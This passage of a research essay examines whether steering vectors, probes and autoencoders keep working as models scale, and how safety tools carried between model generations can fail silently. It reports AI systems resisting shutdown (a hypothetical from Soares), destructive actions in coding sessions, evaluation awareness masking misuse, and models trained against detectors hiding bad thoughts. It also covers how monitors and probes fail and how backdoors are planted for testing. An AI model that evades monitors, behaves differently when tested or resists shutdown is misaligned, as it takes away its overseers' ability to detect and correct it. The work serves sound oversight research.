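Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. Their results fit this explanation poorly. If steering is best 40% of the way through, about 19 layers follow it in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. The fitted effect falls by more than half between the 7B and 13B models, which differ by only five later layers, but barely changes between the 13B and 70B models, which differ by 24. Later computation might still contribute, but the number of later layers alone doesn't predict how much the effect falls.

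Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, is another possible cause of the decline. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. They suggest that training had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal. This would explain the difference between the two directions, and it could also explain the decline with size if the larger models started closer to that maximum. Testing this would require steering the base and chat versions of each size. The main comparison by Wu and colleagues used only base models, so its lack of a clear trend isn't evidence about the effect of post-training.

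Larger models might also be easier to steer in one respect, because they know more. Adding a vector can hardly bring out a concept that a model hasn't learned. In Billa's experiments, when a model answered wrongly, the logit lens rarely showed the right answer at any layer.

### Is superposition the cause?

In the toy model, superposition gives no reason to expect steering to weaken as width grows. If a network like those of Guo and colleagues represents every feature, and E features are active on an average input, the activation vector's length is about √(4E/3), because the average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3. When E is 50, that length is about 8.2. Steering with c = 0.25 adds a vector a quarter as long along one feature's direction, which raises that feature's reading by about 2, twice the average strength of an active feature, at any width.

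The push also disturbs features that overlap with the steered one. For a typical overlap of 1/√m, the disturbance is about c√(4E/3)/√m, or c times the standard deviation of the existing crosstalk. Quadrupling the network's width halves the disturbance if E stays the same, but the disturbance doesn't change if E grows in proportion to the width. The steered feature is no harder to move in either case.

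A larger E could still make steering look weaker in raw units, because more active features make the activation vector longer, and a steering vector of fixed length would then be a smaller fraction of it. This would happen even without superposition, if every feature had its own direction. The calculation also ignores that real steering vectors are estimates and can mix several features.

Several of the papers mention superposition or interference between features, but none tests either as a cause of changes with model size. Ali and colleagues found that the best layers for steering towards and away from refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model. They say this could be evidence of superposition, with features more finely distributed across layers in larger models. A shift of one or two layers in three models is very weak evidence,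 and they didn't measure overlap between features.

*Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations instead of adding to them, attributes changes in benchmark accuracy at some angles to interference between features and says that smaller models are more susceptible. This explanation is an interpretation of the accuracy scores. If it is correct, steering should have fewer side effects in larger models, as in the toy model when E stays the same.

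Raj came closer to measuring interference by calculating the overlap between the directions for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, and checking whether steering one behaviour changed another. The more two directions overlapped, the more steering one behaviour tended to affect the other, but the relationship was modest. All four of his models are about the same size, so his results can't show whether these side effects shrink as models widen.

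## What follows for safety methods carried from one model to the next?

A safety tool that works on one model can fail on the next, and whether anyone notices depends on what developers carry over. They will usually notice if they fit a new tool and test it, and can easily miss the failure if they reuse an old tool, threshold or test. The worry, stated as an argument, runs like this:

1. Developers learn to monitor and correct models on one generation.
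2. The next generation behaves a little better on every test, so nothing looks wrong.
3. Inside the new model, the way it represents features has changed in kind.
4. A probe, steering vector or dictionary that used to work now gives wrong readings, which look normal.
5. Developers rely on these readings and miss the behaviour they were watching for.

A model's loss can improve smoothly while its internal representation changes regime. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, the loss has the same value and slope on both sides of the critical width, so it would not be obvious from a loss curve that a network had crossed it. It is unclear whether language models cross such a boundary, since Liu and colleagues saw only one regime between 100 million and 70 billion parameters.

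### The case that warning will come too late

The closest published arguments concern a model's goals rather than its features. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects AI systems to eventually become highly capable in areas far from their training, and expects their good behaviour not to carry over. He imagines a company that trains its systems in video games to follow instructions and to let certain characters shut them down. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes generally capable and starts to resist shutdown.

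Soares's reason is that accurate beliefs and good planning help in almost every environment, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills, while nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its developers want. His main example is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people invented condoms. Before the change, he expects systems to improve on measures of alignment "in ways that I expect to build a false sense of security".

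Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that discovering problems late could be fatal. Developers can learn from the failures of weak systems but not from a failure that kills everyone, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try". He expects many problems to appear only at dangerous levels of capability, and thinks a fast gain in capability could simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. He also doubts that reading a model's internals would save us, partly because its concepts may be nothing like ours.

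Both rely heavily on evolution, the only case in which an optimisation process has produced general intelligence. Soares admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because he has already seen most of the advance evidence he expects. The argument about tools is easier to test, because researchers can fit the same kind of probe to every size of model in a family and see whether it stops working.

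### The case that repeated deployment gives enough warning

OpenAI used to think of artificial general intelligence as arriving in one sudden step, and at first withheld GPT-2 partly for that reason. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, instead describes a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can release each system, see how it fails in real use and apply the lessons to the next one.

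OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the best recent example. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

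This episode supports both sides. OpenAI found the failures before it expanded access, as the case for repeated deployment predicts, but its existing evaluations did not detect them. The failures were visible in the model's behavior, whereas a wrong probe reading may not be, so deployment exposes it only if someone compares the probe with other evidence.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI objects that the post leaves the expected pace of progress unclear and that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In the older *Planning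 for AGI and beyond*, it also expected to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

Some people argue that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, the reverse of Soares's claim. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

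For probes and similar tools, I think it matters more whether developers retest after each step than who is right about the pace of progress.

### What exactly do developers carry over?

Developers can carry over a fitted object (such as a direction, threshold or dictionary), the procedure for making one, or a forecast of how well the next one will work, and these fail in different ways.

| Carried over | Example | How a failure appears |
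|---|---|---|
| Fitted object, different width | A direction with 4,096 coordinates, on a model of width 8,192 | The tool can't run |
| Fitted object, same width | An old probe on an updated model | Silently, as plausible but wrong scores |
| Threshold | An old alarm level on a new probe | Silently, until someone counts alarms on harmless inputs |
| Recipe | The same layer, strength or number of labels | Usually at refitting, as a poor score |
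| Forecast | A predicted probe error | At refitting, as a gap between prediction and measurement |

The argument is weakest for changes in width, where the theory of superposition seems most relevant. The boundary in the toy model depends on width, but a direction fitted at one width can't be applied at another, so it can't produce wrong results that go unnoticed.

A probe can still be reused by accident when two models share a width. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B do, so a last-token probe trained on one would run on the other, though a CC++ probe wouldn't because the 32B model has more layers. A threshold is even easier to reuse by accident because it is a single number that can be applied to any probe. Shire and Kim found a fifteenfold rise in false alarms after an update that barely changed how well the probe ranked its inputs.

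Developers usually discover a bad recipe when they refit on the new model, but they can misread the result. If they always probe the same layer, a low score may only mean that a different layer now works best. A dictionary that is too small is harder to notice, because a missing latent gives no reading.

Test data can also hide a failure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes had difficulty when inputs changed from short to long. A developer who trained and tested on short inputs would see a good score and miss the problem. New probe designs handled long inputs, but broad generalisation also required varied training data.

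Developers will miss a wrong forecast only if they rely on it instead of measuring. Wu and Wei point out that a poor fit shows up first among the smaller models. On five of their six tasks, the measured errors differed from the fitted line by 0.005 to 0.010 on average, compared with 0.016 for policy violations. Fitting the law to more model sizes also helps. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 forecasts were within 0.02 when they fitted it to three sizes, and 10 of 12 were when they used six.

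A forecast fitted on one side of a boundary could be badly wrong on the other. Such an error would be a useful warning, because a large gap between prediction and measurement is one of the few visible signs that a model has changed qualitatively.

### What laboratories do

Published practice favours refitting, at least for probes and autoencoders. Wu and Wei, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that developers must retrain a probe for each new model and each new type of harm. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed Google DeepMind's use of probes to detect misuse in Gemini. They recommend pairing probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models instructed to judge the same text. The pairing gave the best accuracy for a small amount of computation, because probes need very little.

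Anthropic describes its use of these tools in system cards, which laboratories publish to report a model's abilities and safety tests. Its 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the first to include evaluation tools from mechanistic interpretability. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still called its use of autoencoders and related methods an experiment.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a snapshot saved during post-training, reading a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automated pipeline that picked out latents for concepts such as deception and evaluation awareness, and checked samples of the model's post-training transcripts for them.

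To decide which readings to trust, Anthropic tested whether changing a representation changed the model's behaviour. Its researchers cut off recorded coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, then had the model continue many times with and without steering. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length, as Wu and colleagues do to make strengths comparable between models. Steering towards calm made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less, and steering towards frustration made them rarer. Unsteered sessions also had calmer readings before destructive actions.

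The researchers also found that strongly amplifying a latent for a bad action often suppressed the action. When they amplified a latent for unsafe code, the model tended to refuse the task, and when they pushed the latent the other way, it did the task by ordinary means. This matters for monitoring because a high reading may come before either a bad action or a refusal.

The other limit is that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, so a steering test on an early snapshot is poor evidence about the released model. This is also the nearest documented parallel to the worry, because an autoencoder trained on one snapshot would run on a later one and give readings that look normal. But the result doesn't show that the readings were wrong, because a latent can keep detecting the same concept while the model uses it differently.

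Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its analysis of the model's internals in a section called "Reliability of this assessment", which suggests that the company uses this analysis mainly to question its behavioural results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an example from the Opus 4.6 card. When researchers suppressed the model's representations of being in a test, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look safer than it is in real use. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the model would also suspect a test when it encountered misuse in real use.

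In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also finds that autoencoders work less well than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. He values autoencoders for suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but gaps in a dictionary are hardest to notice when researchers use it this way. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues for using a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence.

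### Which checks to run, and in what order

The checks below start with the simplest explanations for a wrong reading, so developers don't spend weeks studying an apparent change in the model that was caused by an old threshold.

Developers should refit the tool on the exact snapshot they will release, set a new threshold, and choose settings on different data from the data they score. When Wu and colleagues looked for single neurons that respond to a concept, the neurons in one model separated the concept from other inputs by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to pick them, but by only about 2 on new data.

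**One check is to compare the score with a forecast from smaller models.** The forecast has to be written down before anyone sees the score. For Qwen2.5-32B, the law Wu and Wei fitted to sizes up to 14B predicted an error of 0.065 on the truth dataset with a million labels. A measured error of 0.13 would have missed that forecast by more than 0.05, the margin that covered nearly all their forecasts, and would have been a reason to stop and investigate. This check needs at least three smaller models from the same family, which outside researchers may not have.

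**One way to check a method on a new model is to look for something known to be there.** Wu and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of a city named in the prompt from all 17 models they tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. If a probing set-up can't do this on a new model, the set-up is probably at fault. Dictionaries can be checked in the same way with lists of facts that the model can recite, such as the London boroughs.

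Developers can also plant a feature by training a copy of the model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, then check whether the tool detects it. Wu and Wei cite earlier work in which probes detected whether a model with such a backdoor was about to defect. A planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that arises by itself, so missing it is a serious failure, but detecting it is only modest evidence that the tool works.

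A tool can also find things that aren't there. Controls that use random directions, shuffled labels or a classifier that sees only the text help catch this. For steering, Anthropic's results also support trying several strengths in both directions and reading the outputs, because a count of bad actions alone would not have shown whether the model refused an action or never considered it.

Comparing probe results with the model's behaviour comes last because behavioural evidence is hard to interpret. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that reading a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. If a probe raises an alarm and the behaviour looks fine, developers shouldn't automatically trust the behaviour,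 since probes are most valuable when behaviour is misleading.

None of this fully protects a tool that developers have used in training. Yudkowsky warns that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes them harder to detect. Refitting may not recover the thoughts that became harder to detect, because the new probe's labels would have to come from cases someone had already caught. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some monitors out of training and watching for cases where only those monitors raise an alarm.
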